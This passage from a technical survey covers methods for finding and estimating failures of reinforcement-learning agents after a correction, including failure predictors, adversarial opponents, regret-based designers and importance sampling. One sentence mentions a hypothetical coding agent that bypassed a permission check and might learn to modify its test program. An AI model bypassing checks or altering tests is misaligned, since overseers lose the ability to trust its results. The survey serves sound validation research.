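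The clusters also show that a crash count can be much higher than the number of distinct kinds of failure. MDPFuzz's 11,945 crashes on BipedalWalker formed only 13 clusters, and in a sample that Kang and colleagues inspected, crashes from the same cluster had very similar causes. One cluster contained forward falls and another backward falls. Kang and colleagues nevertheless treat two crashes as different if either the starting state or the path differs, because similar crashes can have different causes. In their example, a car hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions, once because it misjudged the situation and once because it reacted too slowly.

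Quality diversity is designed to produce variety, but it produced hardly more than random testing on BipedalWalker and less on CARLA. Its tests were more likely to find crashes, however. On BipedalWalker, 5.6% of them ended in a crash, compared with 3.3% for MDPFuzz and 1.8% for random testing, but it ran fewer than a third as many tests as random testing in the same 12 hours. It would therefore suit a slow simulator or a real robot better. Random testing also looks weaker in studies that give every method the same number of tests, as the STARLA experiments did, because it loses the advantage of running more tests. The methods rarely found crashes from the same initial seeds, so testers with enough time should run more than one.

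*Failure-Based Testing* instead measures the number of tests until the first failure. Its method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), does not use rewards. Testers specify which starting conditions make the task hardest, such as a high initial speed, and PRT tries these first while spreading its tests evenly. If a condition ranges from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test would use 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test. The one after that would use 0.5, which is 0.2 away. PRT reaches the edges of the range early, and testers can remap the range if the hardest cases lie in the middle.

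The table gives the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repeats.

| Task | PRT | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | Quality diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 63 | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 | 1,617 |
| Lunar lander | 70 | 533 | 616 | 614 | 567 |
| Car on a hill | 444 | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 | 656 |
| Walking humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,117 | 1,789 |

PRT needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing, but the reduction for the humanoid may be closer to 40%. That agent failed in 112 of 100,000 random tests, so random testing should need about 890 tests on average to find a failure, and the 1,261 it needed was probably bad luck.

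Random testing beat the other three methods in the table on the first two tasks. In the pole task, every successful run earns the same reward, so the reward can't guide a search toward failures. MDPFuzz did best on the hill task, where low rewards surround the failures, but its 96 tests don't include the 2,000 successful runs it received beforehand.

PRT also spread its starting states more evenly than any other method, as measured by entropy, which is higher when points are more widely scattered. Quality diversity scored far lower than random testing on this measure because it keeps altering failures it has already found, and it missed one group of failures with the pole entirely. Evenly spread starting states don't guarantee varied behaviour, though. In the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, SeqDivFuzz's crashes on BipedalWalker came from eight clusters of starting states but showed only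 two clusters of behaviour.

After a correction, testers could give priority to the conditions that the correction was about, such as people nearby, and use evenly spaced tests to find the other failures. Starting with the hardest conditions may be a mistake, because a correction can break easy cases too. The failure with one person in a doorway counts as a break because that case is easy for the old robot.

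### Evolving scenarios for two versions

CoCoMagic, which Yousefizadeh and colleagues designed for updated driving software, looks for varied failures and compares software versions in the same search. It keeps the driving scenarios and the changes applied to them in two separate populations, which are easier to search than one population of complete tests. Neither a scenario nor a change can be scored alone, so the algorithm scores combinations of the two.

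When two scenarios produce offspring, they exchange weather, objects and traffic but keep the route and the tested car. The score is the difference in how far the old and updated versions violate a metamorphic rule. Suppose a car should slow down by at least 10 kilometres per hour when fog appears. If the old version slows down by 8 and the updated one by 1, the violations are 2 and 9, so the score is 7. If both slow down by only 1, the score is zero, even though both break the rule. Yousefizadeh and colleagues want to find improvements as well as declines, so testers looking for declines need to check which version did worse.

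To preserve variety, the algorithm keeps an archive, storing the highest-scoring candidate first and then repeatedly adding whichever candidate differs most from those already there. It measures difference by objects, positions and weather, not by what the car did, so the archive may still contain the same mistake in several settings. A further step learns readable rules from the results, of the form "if these conditions hold, the versions differ". These rules could help engineers notice when many archived scenarios show the same failure.

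CoCoMagic's advantage over simpler searches held across a wide range of simulation budgets, but Yousefizadeh and colleagues tested it on only one driving system.

### Trained opponents

If other agents share the environment, testers can also search over how those agents behave. Adam Gleave and colleagues did this with simulated two-player games in their 2020 paper *Adversarial Policies*. They froze a trained agent and used reinforcement learning to train an opponent solely to beat it. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. The trained blocker dropped to the floor and lay in odd positions instead of blocking, and the runner often fell over without being touched. The runner did much better against this opponent when it could no longer see the blocker's position, which means that seeing the blocker was what disrupted its behavior.

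Unlike in adaptive stress testing, the opponent loses no reward for unlikely behaviour. It has to obey the rules of the game, but it may act in ways no ordinary player ever would. The failures it finds matter most if somebody has a reason to look for them. Researchers have since trained opponents against Go programs that developers had repaired after earlier attacks.

An opponent trained against a corrected agent may exploit a weakness that the old agent shares. Testers can check this by running the same opponent against the old agent. They need to run the opponent itself rather than replay its recorded moves, because it reacts to the other player's moves. They could also train the opponent against both agents at once, as in differential adaptive stress testing. Training usually settles on one way to beat the agent, so testers would need several opponents, trained from different random starts,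 to find several kinds of failure.

### Regret and impossible environments

A learned adversary can also design the environment, for example by placing walls in a maze. If it earns reward whenever the tested agent fails, it will simply wall off the goal. Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues solved this problem in 2020 with PAIRED, an algorithm that rewards the designer for regret. Regret is the difference between what the best possible policy would earn in an environment and what the tested agent earns there:

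regret(e) = max over π of U(π, e) − U(tested agent, e)

Here, e is the environment, π is any policy and U is the expected reward. In an impossible environment, the best policy earns no more than the tested agent, so the regret is zero and the designer gets no reward. The designer earns reward only by finding environments that the tested agent fails but another agent could solve.

Nobody knows the best policy, so PAIRED trains a second agent and uses its reward to estimate what the best policy would earn. PAIRED was made to produce training environments that get harder as an agent improves. To use it for testing, engineers would freeze the tested agent and train only the designer and the second agent. The second agent would then be similar to the extra agent that Kang and colleagues used to rule out impossible tests, but it would guide the search as well as filter the results.

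Using the old agent as the reference changes the search in another way. In this made-up example, a successful delivery earns 1 and a failed one earns 0.

| Environment | Corrected agent | Old agent | Trained second agent | Regret against second agent | Regret against old agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crowded lobby | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person in the doorway | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
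| Empty corridor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The designer earns no reward for the locked door with either reference. With the old agent as the reference, it also earns none for the lobby, where the corrected robot fails but did no better before the correction. Only the doorway, where the correction made the robot worse, still earns it a reward. Regret is negative where the correction helped, so the designer avoids those environments too.

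The old agent needs no further training, whereas a poorly trained second agent may fail in solvable environments and hide the tested agent's mistakes. But engineers who also want to find avoidable failures shared by both versions should run a separate search with a trained second agent.

Maximising regret doesn't ensure variety, because a designer that has found the doorway failure can keep placing people in doorways. Engineers could store the environment with the highest regret in each cell of a behaviour grid, so that a lift failure would stay in the results even if the doorway failure always scored higher.

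## Using the old agent's failures to guide the search

The old agent's training log can also help a search decide which situations to try first, because it contains thousands of episodes, many of which ended in failure. A good agent fails too rarely to provide this information itself. Uesato and colleagues trained five simulated humanoids to stand without falling, using fewer than 300,000 episodes for each. The median agent then fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so running it for as long as it had trained would produce about three falls, far too few to learn which starting poses are dangerous.

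### Learning from weaker versions

Versions of the agent from earlier in its training fail much more often, so Uesato and colleagues learn from those. They train a failure predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability of failure from a given starting state. Its training examples are the starting states and results in the log. It also receives two numbers that distinguish weak versions from strong ones: how far training had progressed, and how much randomness the training algorithm was adding to the agent's actions. They leave out the beginning of training, when the agent fails very often. The search then repeats three steps:

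1. Draw many starting states from ordinary operation (1,000 for a simulated racing car, 10,000 for the humanoid).
2. Compute the predictor's estimate for each of them.
3. Run the agent only from the state with the highest estimate, and stop if it fails.

The first two steps take little compute because they don't need the simulator. The search draws new candidates each time because the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor were perfect, the best strategy would be to find the single most dangerous state and run the agent from there until it failed. But the state an imperfect predictor rates most dangerous might be harmless, and a search that used only that state would never end.

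The estimates tend to be too high because the predictor learned from weaker agents. This does no harm as long as the predictor ranks the states correctly. Suppose a weak version fails in 20% of episodes from state A and 2% from state B, and the final agent fails 1,000 times less often in both, at 0.02% and 0.002%. A predictor that still gives 20% and 2% overestimates both rates by a factor of 1,000, but the search still picks A because its estimate is higher.

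Uesato and colleagues write this ideal case as f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ), where f is the probability of failure, g(x) is how dangerous the starting state x is, and h(θ) is how unreliable version θ of the agent is. For any one version, h multiplies every state's estimate by the same number, so an error in h can't change the order of the states. The predictor therefore only has to learn g, and weak versions of the agent supply many more failures to learn it from. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that real agents don't follow this formula exactly.

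### Episodes until the first failure

The table shows how many episodes each method needed on average to find a failure. Each cell gives the median of five agents, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Task | Failure predictor | Replay of old failures | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | – | 1,000 (200–2,700) |
| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |

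The time savings were smaller but still large. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours to find a failure. The predictor took 70 minutes to train, and the search then took 6 minutes.

Having a predictor matters more than the number of candidates. With a tenth as many candidates, the median search took 23 episodes instead of 5 for driving, and 173 instead of 33 for the humanoid. With ten times as many, the search was about twice as fast. So the predictor ranked candidates reliably even at the very top, where a few bad estimates could have misled the search.

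These agents came at the end of one continuous training run. Uesato and colleagues didn't correct a fault in any of them and then repeat the search.

### Replaying old failures

Replay is simpler because it needs no predictor. Testers run the agent from every starting state that led to a failure during training, starting with the most recent. For the median humanoid, finding a failure this way took about a tenth as many episodes as random testing.

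Replay found nothing for one of the five humanoids because it had learned to handle all of its old failures, but random testing later found others. Replay didn't help with driving either, because the cars had not failed on any of the training tracks that could also occur in the test. There were fewer than 20 of these, and the cars had trained on tracks with sharper bends than the test tracks.

Replaying the old agent's failures after a correction is a good way to check whether the fault is gone. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) separates tracking known failures from looking for new ones. In its example, a coding agent that used to bypass a permission check might learn to modify its test program instead, which the original tests would miss.

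A break is a case where the old agent does better than the corrected one, so replaying states where the old agent always failed cannot reveal one. But the log also contains failures of earlier versions that the old agent learned to avoid. Retraining can undo that learning, as Wołczyk and colleagues found with their robot arm, so testers should keep these cases and replay them after every correction.

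### Searching the predictor instead of the simulator

In software testing, a surrogate model is a substitute for the simulator that takes less compute to run, such as a failure predictor. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) trains a failure predictor in much the same way, but searches its estimates more thoroughly. The paper's tool, Indago, changes a starting state step by step to raise the estimate, and runs the agent only from the final result. It chooses each change by computing how strongly each number in the state's description affects the estimate, so it turns the car if that would raise the estimate most.

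The experiments used a car that parks itself, a walking humanoid and a car on a winding road. Each search method produced 100 tests per run, and the table gives the average number of failures over ten runs. Both Indago searches started from old failures.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of many random candidates, as in Uesato and colleagues | 13 | 1 | 5 |
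| Indago with hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago with a genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replay of old failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

Among the search methods, the genetic algorithm found the most failures, but nearly all of its parking failures came from one cluster of similar starting states. Hill climbing, which improves a single candidate at a time, found fewer failures, but they were more varied. Replay did best on parking and poorly on the humanoid. Biagiola and Tonella recommend using both replay and search because they tend to find different failures.

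Only 24% of the states that the parking predictor classed as failures were failures, and it missed 83% of the real ones. Using it still raised the number of failures found from 1 to at least 13, which supports the view that a search needs only a rough ranking of states.

In a further experiment, they trained the agents on easier tasks, so that the old failures were few or no longer useful. Replay then found only 1, 1 and 2 failures. They replaced the pass-or-fail results with a measure of how close each episode came to failing, such as how low the humanoid sank or how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. With this measure, hill climbing from random starts found 3, 12 and 10 failures. This should be useful after a correction, because a near miss by the old agent shows where a small change in behaviour would cause a failure. But someone has to choose a good measure. For parking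 they used the length of the episode, which did no better than pass or fail, possibly because an episode can also be long when the car starts far from its space.

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three tasks and more of the log. It trains a world model, a network that predicts, step by step, the agent's observations and actions and whether the episode will end. From a new starting state, the model generates several complete episodes without the simulator, and the state's score is the average of their failure estimates. With the same number of simulator runs, the best searches guided by these scores found 29%, 22% and 79% more new failures than the best searches guided by earlier surrogates.

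### When a correction breaks something unrelated

All of these predictors assume that related agents fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues state this assumption and add that their method is insufficient if the tested agent's failures look nothing like those of the earlier versions. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that steadily improves, because most of its remaining failures are ones it had before. A correction can violate it by introducing a break, which is a failure where the old agent succeeded. The old agent's failures don't show where such a break is, because they show only where the old fault was.

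Suppose the old delivery robot hits someone in 5% of crowded corridors and gets stuck in 2% of doorways with a person in them. After the correction, it fails in 0.1% of the corridors and 97% of the doorways. The order of the two failure rates has reversed, so no single g(x) fits both robots. A predictor trained on the old robot will direct the search toward the corridors.

In the parking task, Xu and colleagues reran 4,547 starting states from the training log with the final agent. They found that 71 recorded failures had become successes and 20 recorded successes had become failures. The final agent failed in about 1.4% of these states, or roughly 64, so nearly a third of its failures were in states that a predictor trained on the log would have rated as safe. Some of the 20 recorded successes may have been luck, because training algorithms add random actions. Still, the old results were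 already a poor guide to many of the remaining failures after ordinary training, with no deliberate correction.

A misleading predictor can be much worse than none. If the predictor ranks a state above a fraction r of all states, choosing the highest-ranked of n candidates tests that state n · rⁿ⁻¹ times as often as random testing does. With 1,000 candidates, a state ranked above 99.9% of the others gets about 370 times as many tests as random testing would give it, while a state ranked above only 99% gets about 1/23 as many. If the doorway had that lower rank, the search would need roughly 460,000 episodes to find the failure, compared with 20,000 for random testing. Using more candidates would make the search even slower, although it made the search faster when the predictor was right.

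To estimate failure rates, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, so that the total amount of testing is never more than about twice what random testing alone would need. Testers of a corrected agent could split their search the same way.

The predictor's rankings also depend on whether the old agent failed before it succeeded. If early versions of the robot got stuck in doorways before learning to edge past people, the log contains those failures, and a predictor trained on it may still rank doorways highly. If every version got through, the log has no doorway failures to learn from. A predictor trained on the whole history is therefore better at finding skills that the correction has undone than problems that no earlier version had.

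### Predictors for a corrected agent

Testers could look for examples closer to the corrected agent. If the correction was a retraining run, they could save partly corrected versions along the way and run each in pairs with the old agent. The predictor would then learn from episodes in which only the partly corrected version failed, so that it predicts breaks rather than failures in general. This helps only if breaks are more common in these versions than in the finished one. That may be true if retraining disrupts a lot at first and then settles down, but the saved versions won't contain a break that appears in the last few updates.

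Exaggerating the correction might work better. A robot retrained to slow down twice as much as intended would probably get stuck for the same reason as the corrected robot, but far more often than once in 20,000 deliveries. Testers could then use its failures to guide the search, as Uesato and colleagues used the failures of weaker versions of their agent.

Testers can also repeat the correction several times, with different random seeds or slightly different data, and pool the breaks from all the versions. Breaks caused by a gap in the training data, such as a lack of people standing still, should appear in most versions, while those caused by chance in one training run will not. To find out how much the versions have in common, testers can train the predictor on four of them and check whether it ranks the breaks of a fifth highly.

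Testers could also search only the episodes that contain a changed-action state, since the correction can't have broken any others if both agents are deterministic and run with the same random numbers. If 200 of 100,000 logged episodes contain such a state, the search becomes 500 times shorter and misses none of the logged breaks, regardless of where the old agent failed. The retrained delivery robot acts differently in 60% of deliveries, so its search would be only 1.7 times shorter. In that case, testers could rank the remaining episodes with a predictor.

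Testers who have a world model could adapt it to the corrected agent. A correction changes the agent but not the environment, so only the part of the model that predicts the agent's actions is out of date. Testers could replace that part with the corrected agent, which would act on the model's predicted observations. The predictions would be least reliable in situations the old agent never reached, and the corrected agent may well break there.

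Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on a corrected agent. The restriction to changed-action states is supported by a proof, and testers can work out in advance how much testing it will save. The other remedies depend on guesses about where breaks occur, so it makes sense to start with the restriction and add a predictor only if too many episodes remain.

### Reusing a trained adversary

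When the search itself uses reinforcement learning, testers can reuse the adversary trained against the old agent instead of a list of failures. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, found that simply continuing to train that adversary against the corrected agent often produces a worse adversary than training one from scratch.

They instead keep the earlier adversaries unchanged and train a new one alongside them. Each adversary estimates the value of every possible disturbance in a state s, and the method combines the estimates:

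Q(s) = w₀(s) · Q_new(s) + w₁(s) · Q₁(s) + … + w_k(s) · Q_k(s)

Q₁ to Q_k come from the adversaries for k earlier systems, and Q_new comes from a new adversary that starts from scratch. The weights add up to 1, and the method learns them separately for each state. It can therefore rely on an old adversary where its attacks still work and on the new one elsewhere.

In one test, Corso and Kochenderfer use a car with a blind spot and a pedestrian who crosses the road. In one series, the blind spot shrinks from 30 degrees to 6 over ten versions of the car but always points the same way, so old attacks remain partly useful. In another series, each car's blind spot points in a different direction, so an old adversary sends the pedestrian to a place that the new car can see. For such cases, the method also learns to transform the old adversary's inputs and outputs, which can in effect turn its attack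 towards the new blind spot. They report that reuse can give the search a better start and a better final result, with fewer training steps.

A correction that breaks something resembles a blind spot that has moved. But the old adversary may hinder differential adaptive stress testing, where the reward is lowest when the old agent fails and the corrected one succeeds. An adversary trained to defeat the old agent leads the search to those scenarios whenever the correction has worked. In that case, testers should probably train a new adversary from scratch or reuse one from an earlier differential search.

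In *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) want to reuse an adversary without further training, so that developers can quickly test each small change to a program before accepting it. Replaying a recorded failure may no longer make the system fail after a change, because the recording doesn't respond to the system's new behavior. An adversary that chooses each move after seeing the system's latest one can adapt.

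They also prove that if the old system violated its requirement by a margin τ, and the change shifts everything the requirement measures by at most ε, the same test makes the new system violate it too as long as ε is smaller than τ. For example, suppose the delivery robot has to stay 2 metres away from people and the adversary made it come within 1.7 metres, a margin of 0.3. If the change never shifts the distance between the robot and a person by more than 0.2 metres, the robot still comes too close.

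In the main experiment by Qin and colleagues, an adversary chases another agent around a grid. The adversary trained on a 4 by 4 grid against an agent that moved two cells at a time, and it succeeded from 68% of starting positions. The table shows the results after the researchers changed the game without retraining the adversary.

| Change | Trained adversary | Random adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 3% |
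| Agent moves 1 cell at a time | 68% | 7% |
| Agent moves 4 cells at a time | 73% | 3% |
| Grid of 5 by 5 cells | 70% | 1% |
| Grid of 10 by 10 cells | 9% | 0.3% |

The adversary coped well with a faster or slower agent but not with a much larger grid. In all these tests, the agent followed the same handwritten rule for running away, but a correction usually changes the rule.

The proof has a similar limit. It guarantees that an old violation survives any change in behaviour smaller than the margin, so a correction that removes the violation must have changed the behaviour by at least that much. The guarantee therefore applies only to faults that the correction failed to fix, and not to breaks, where the old agent had no violation.

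An adversary trained against the old agent might still find some failures in the corrected one by accident. Suppose it controls a pedestrian and learned to step in front of the old delivery robot to cause a collision. The corrected robot stops in time, but the pedestrian keeps standing in its way and the parcel never arrives. Testers would notice this only if they checked every requirement after each run, including those the adversary wasn't trained to violate.

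## Estimating how often the corrected agent still fails

A good predictor or adversary makes failures common during testing. If the delivery robot gets stuck in 100 of 1,000 targeted tests, engineers know that the correction left a fault, but the 10% depends on how they searched and isn't the robot's failure rate in normal use. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues measured a simulated car's crash rate under both targeted testing and normal traffic. It crashed in about 1 in 300 episodes when a trained adversary controlled some of the traffic, and in about 1 in 6 million when all traffic behaved normally.

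### Weighting each test

Importance sampling recovers the ordinary failure rate from targeted tests. Testers draw scenarios from a proposal distribution q, which picks suspected failures more often than the ordinary distribution p does. They then give each scenario x a weight:

W(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimated failure rate is the average of weight times result over n tests:

P̂ = (1/n) × [W(x₁)·C₁ + W(x₂)·C₂ + … + W(xₙ)·Cₙ]

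Here, C is 1 if the agent failed in that test and 0 if it didn't.

The doorway case has an ordinary probability of 1 in 20,000, or 0.00005. Suppose it comes up in 10% of tests drawn from the proposal, and the corrected robot gets stuck every time. Each failure then has a weight of 0.00005 / 0.1 = 0.0005. In 1,000 tests, the robot fails about 100 times, so the weights add up to about 0.05. Dividing by 1,000 gives about 0.00005, which is the correct rate.

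The standard error of this estimate is about 9.5% of the rate. Ordinary testing needs far more episodes to be as precise. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a failure probability near 10^(−r) with an error of 10% takes about 10^(r+2) runs. That is enough runs to produce about 100 failures, which would take 2 million ordinary deliveries.

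An estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions is the true value. Importance sampling is unbiased if q(x) is above zero for every failure scenario that can occur in ordinary operation. The proposal picks such a scenario with probability q(x), and multiplying by the weight p(x)/q(x) leaves p(x). If the proposal can never pick a failure scenario, every estimate leaves out its share of the failure rate. For example, a proposal that always puts people near the robot misses all failures in empty corridors. The weights also depend on the disturbance model. If people stand in doorways twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of doorway failures will be half the real rate.

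### The proposal with the least variance

All proposals that meet this condition give the right answer on average, but some need far fewer tests than others. If a scenario fully determines whether the agent fails, the best proposal picks only failing scenarios, in proportion to their ordinary probability. Every weight then equals the total failure probability, so a single test would give the exact answer. But O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that testers would already have to know the failure probability to construct this proposal.

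Often, testers choose only the starting state and leave the rest of the episode to chance. Uesato and colleagues show that the best proposal is then

q(x) ∝ p(x) · √f(x)

where f(x) is the true probability of failure from starting state x. The variance depends on the sum of p(x)²·f(x)/q(x) over all starting states, and this choice of q makes the sum as small as possible. Suppose the robot is equally likely to start in front of a blocked doorway or in a crowded lobby, and fails every time at the doorway but only 1% of the time in the lobby. The best proposal picks the doorway 10 times as often as the lobby. Picking it 100 times as often would leave too few tests for the lobby, where results vary and testers need many tries to measure the rate.

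Since nobody knows f, Uesato and colleagues use their failure predictor's estimate instead. They draw a starting state from ordinary operation and keep it with a probability equal to the square root of the estimate. Otherwise, they draw again. If the predictor gives a doorway 0.81 and an empty corridor 0.0001, they keep 90% of such doorways and 1% of such corridors. They run the agent only from the states they keep. An inaccurate predictor makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it, provided its estimates stay above zero.

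### A failure that the proposal almost never picks

A proposal can give unbiased estimates that are wrong nearly every time. Suppose the correction also makes the robot miss lifts when the doors are closing, which causes a late delivery in 1 of 10,000 ordinary episodes. The testers don't know this, and their proposal picks the lift case only once in a million tests.

| | Doorway failure | Lift failure |
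|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Probability under the proposal | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Weight of each failure | 0.0005 | 100 |
| Expected number in 1,000 tests | 100 | 0.001 |

The true failure rate is now 3 in 20,000. But 999 out of 1,000 test runs of this size will contain no lift failure and will give estimates close to 1 in 20,000, a third of the true rate. In the remaining run, a single lift failure adds 100/1,000 to the estimate, raising it to about 10%. The average over all runs is correct only because an occasional huge overestimate offsets the underestimates.

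The data from a typical run don't reveal the problem. The usual 95% confidence interval is roughly from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 17,000, which excludes the true rate of 1 in 6,667. Repeating the run gives almost the same answer. Testers sometimes check that the weights of all tests, including those without a failure, average about 1, but this doesn't help either, because leaving out a case with a probability of 1 in 10,000 changes the average by only 0.0001.

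*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and says it can ruin an estimate even though the proposal produces more failures. Estimates for a corrected agent are especially prone to it, because testers usually build the proposal from what they know about the old agent or the correction, and a failure may be unrelated to either.

Testers can limit the error by drawing half of their tests from ordinary operation. Then q(x) is at least half of p(x), so no weight can exceed 2. One lift failure in 1,000 tests would add at most 0.2 percentage points to the estimate instead of 10. Testers would still need about 60,000 tests, half of them ordinary, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one lift failure.

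When Uesato and colleagues run ordinary tests alongside the guided ones, they use the ordinary estimate if it is based on at least several failures and the weighted estimate otherwise. In the lift example, 1,000 ordinary tests would produce 0.15 failures on average, so testers who followed this rule would nearly always use the weighted estimate, which is too low.

### How well the estimates matched the truth

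Uesato and colleagues tested their estimator on the same racing cars and humanoids they had used for failure search. They first measured the true failure rates with 5 million ordinary episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. They then repeated each evaluation many times and counted how often the estimate was within a factor of three of the true rate.

To achieve this in 95% of repeats, the weighted estimator needed 750 driving episodes, while ordinary testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the numbers were 15,000 and 510,000. This 34-fold reduction is much smaller than the roughly 3,000-fold reduction for finding the humanoid's first failure. Unlike a search, which can stop after one failure of any kind, an estimate has to account for all kinds.

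Uesato and colleagues conclude that the predictor has good coverage, meaning that the proposal samples from all possible failures. They argue that if it vastly undersampled any of them, the large weights would make the estimator's variance very large. This is true of the theoretical variance, but testers see only the variance in their data, and low variance there isn't evidence of good coverage. In the lift example, the theoretical variance is enormous, yet even with 15,000 tests per run, about 98.5% of runs contain no lift failure and agree closely with one another.

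The comparison with the true rates is much better evidence. If the proposal had missed most of the failure probability, the estimates would have been too low. But an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate can still leave out nearly two thirds of that probability. The weighted estimator also did better than ordinary testing when Uesato and colleagues used stricter factors, which supports their claim. A proposal could still miss a rare kind of failure that contributes little to the total, though, and they acknowledge that the estimate will often be too low if the predictor underestimates the danger of some starting states. Testers of a corrected agent usually can't compare their estimate with the true rate, because if they could run 20 million ordinary episodes, they wouldn't need the estimator.

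Weighted estimates can also help engineers choose between versions of a correction. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in its training. Ordinary testing found no failures in 36 versions, so it couldn't rank them. With the weighted estimates, they could choose a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by ordinary testing. Reliability went up and down during training, so the last version wasn't a safe choice.

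### Proposals that adapt

Testers without a log of failures can improve the proposal between rounds of simulation. *Adaptive importance sampling for probabilistic validation of advanced driver assistance systems* (Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen, 2006) describes fitting a new proposal to the results of each round. O'Kelly and colleagues did something similar with the cross-entropy method, which some falsification tools also use.

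They simulated a car on about 2 kilometres of highway with five other cars, whose behaviour they had learned from recordings of real traffic. An episode counted as dangerous if the time to a collision fell below a threshold. In each of 100 rounds, they ran 5,000 episodes, selected the most dangerous 1%, weighted these by their ordinary probability and shifted the proposal distribution towards them. The early rounds don't need to contain real failures, because shifting towards the most dangerous episodes still makes failures more likely in later rounds.

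The final proposal boxed in the tested car and made the cars behind it 20% faster. Dangerous episodes became 3 to 10 times as common as in ordinary traffic, and the variance of the estimate fell by a factor of 2 to 16. However, these figures count only the 100,000 simulations used for the estimate, not the 500,000 used to learn the proposal. For another car, which drove using camera images, O'Kelly and colleagues used only 20,000 simulations to learn the proposal and 50,000 for the estimate.

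The results may also show signs of under-coverage. O'Kelly and colleagues report estimates at four danger thresholds for each of two cars, and in seven of the eight cases the weighted estimate is lower than the one from ordinary simulations. At one threshold for each car, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The eight comparisons aren't independent, because the thresholds for each car share the same simulations. Still, a proposal that concentrated on some dangers and neglected others would tend to produce estimates that are too low.

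More recent work deals with this weakness. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) warns that estimates become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions, as they would if a correction broke both doorways and lifts. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee that holds for a limited number of tests. It mentions Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such guarantees, which requires a known upper limit on one test's contribution. In the lift example, this limit is at least 100, so with 1,000 tests the inequality can't rule out a failure rate of 100%. If half of the tests are ordinary, the limit is 2 and the inequality gives a margin of about 8 percentage points, which is still far too wide for failures this rare.

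### Changing only a few moves

In a long episode, the proposal can change the probability of a disturbance at every step, and the episode's weight is the product of the ratios p/q at all its steps. If the proposal doubles the probability of the disturbance at each of 50 steps, the weight is 1/2⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Small differences between episodes then lead to huge differences between their weights, and a few episodes can dominate the estimate.

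Feng and colleagues avoid this by keeping nearly all the ratios at 1. The other cars behave like ordinary traffic, except that at critical moments a trained adversary may make one of them perform a dangerous manoeuvre. If the adversary doubles the probability at only three steps, the weight is 1/8. Feng and colleagues also train the adversary only on steps where a crash could happen soon, which removes more than 99% of the steps from the training data.

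On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, this method needed 91,000 tests on average to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%, compared with 190 million for ordinary traffic simulations. Feng and colleagues checked the results against 234 million ordinary episodes. For each type of crash, the weighted rate matched the rate in those episodes, within the precision of the tests.

One version of the adversary failed this check. It gathered training data with the policy it was learning, while the successful version used a fixed policy. Crashes became much more frequent during training, which would have looked like an improvement judged by the number of crashes alone, but the weighted estimate was too low.

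The successful adversary also gave an accurate estimate for a different driving system, without retraining and with about 1,000 times fewer tests than testing in ordinary traffic would require. Testers may therefore be able to reuse a proposal after a correction, unless the correction causes a new kind of failure.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks among virtual traffic. They reached the same precision with 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculate that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track. Nobody could run that many real drives to check the estimates. A kind of crash that the adversary produced only once in 1,000 tests would have an 86% chance of never occurring in 156 tests.

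*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing and another learned sampling method to a commercial self-driving truck. Both found failures where ordinary simulations had found none, which shows that such methods work on commercial systems as well as on simple research models. However, finding failures is easier than measuring their rate. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats falsification and failure probability estimation as separate topics.

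### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps, so testers don't need a proposal distribution. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) uses such a method to estimate how often a network reaches a faulty state.

Suppose the robot waits at least 30 seconds behind someone in a doorway in 1 of 20 deliveries. In 1 of 10 of those cases, the wait reaches 2 minutes. In 1 of 10 of these it reaches 5 minutes, and in 1 of 10 of these it lasts until the delivery is late. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 1 in 20,000. Testers can estimate each of them separately:

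1. Run 1,000 ordinary deliveries. In about 50 of them, the robot waits for 30 seconds.
2. Save the state of the simulator at that moment in each of the 50 runs. Make 20 copies of each state and continue them with new random numbers.
3. About 100 of these 1,000 copies reach a wait of 2 minutes. Save and copy them in the same way, and repeat until some deliveries are late.
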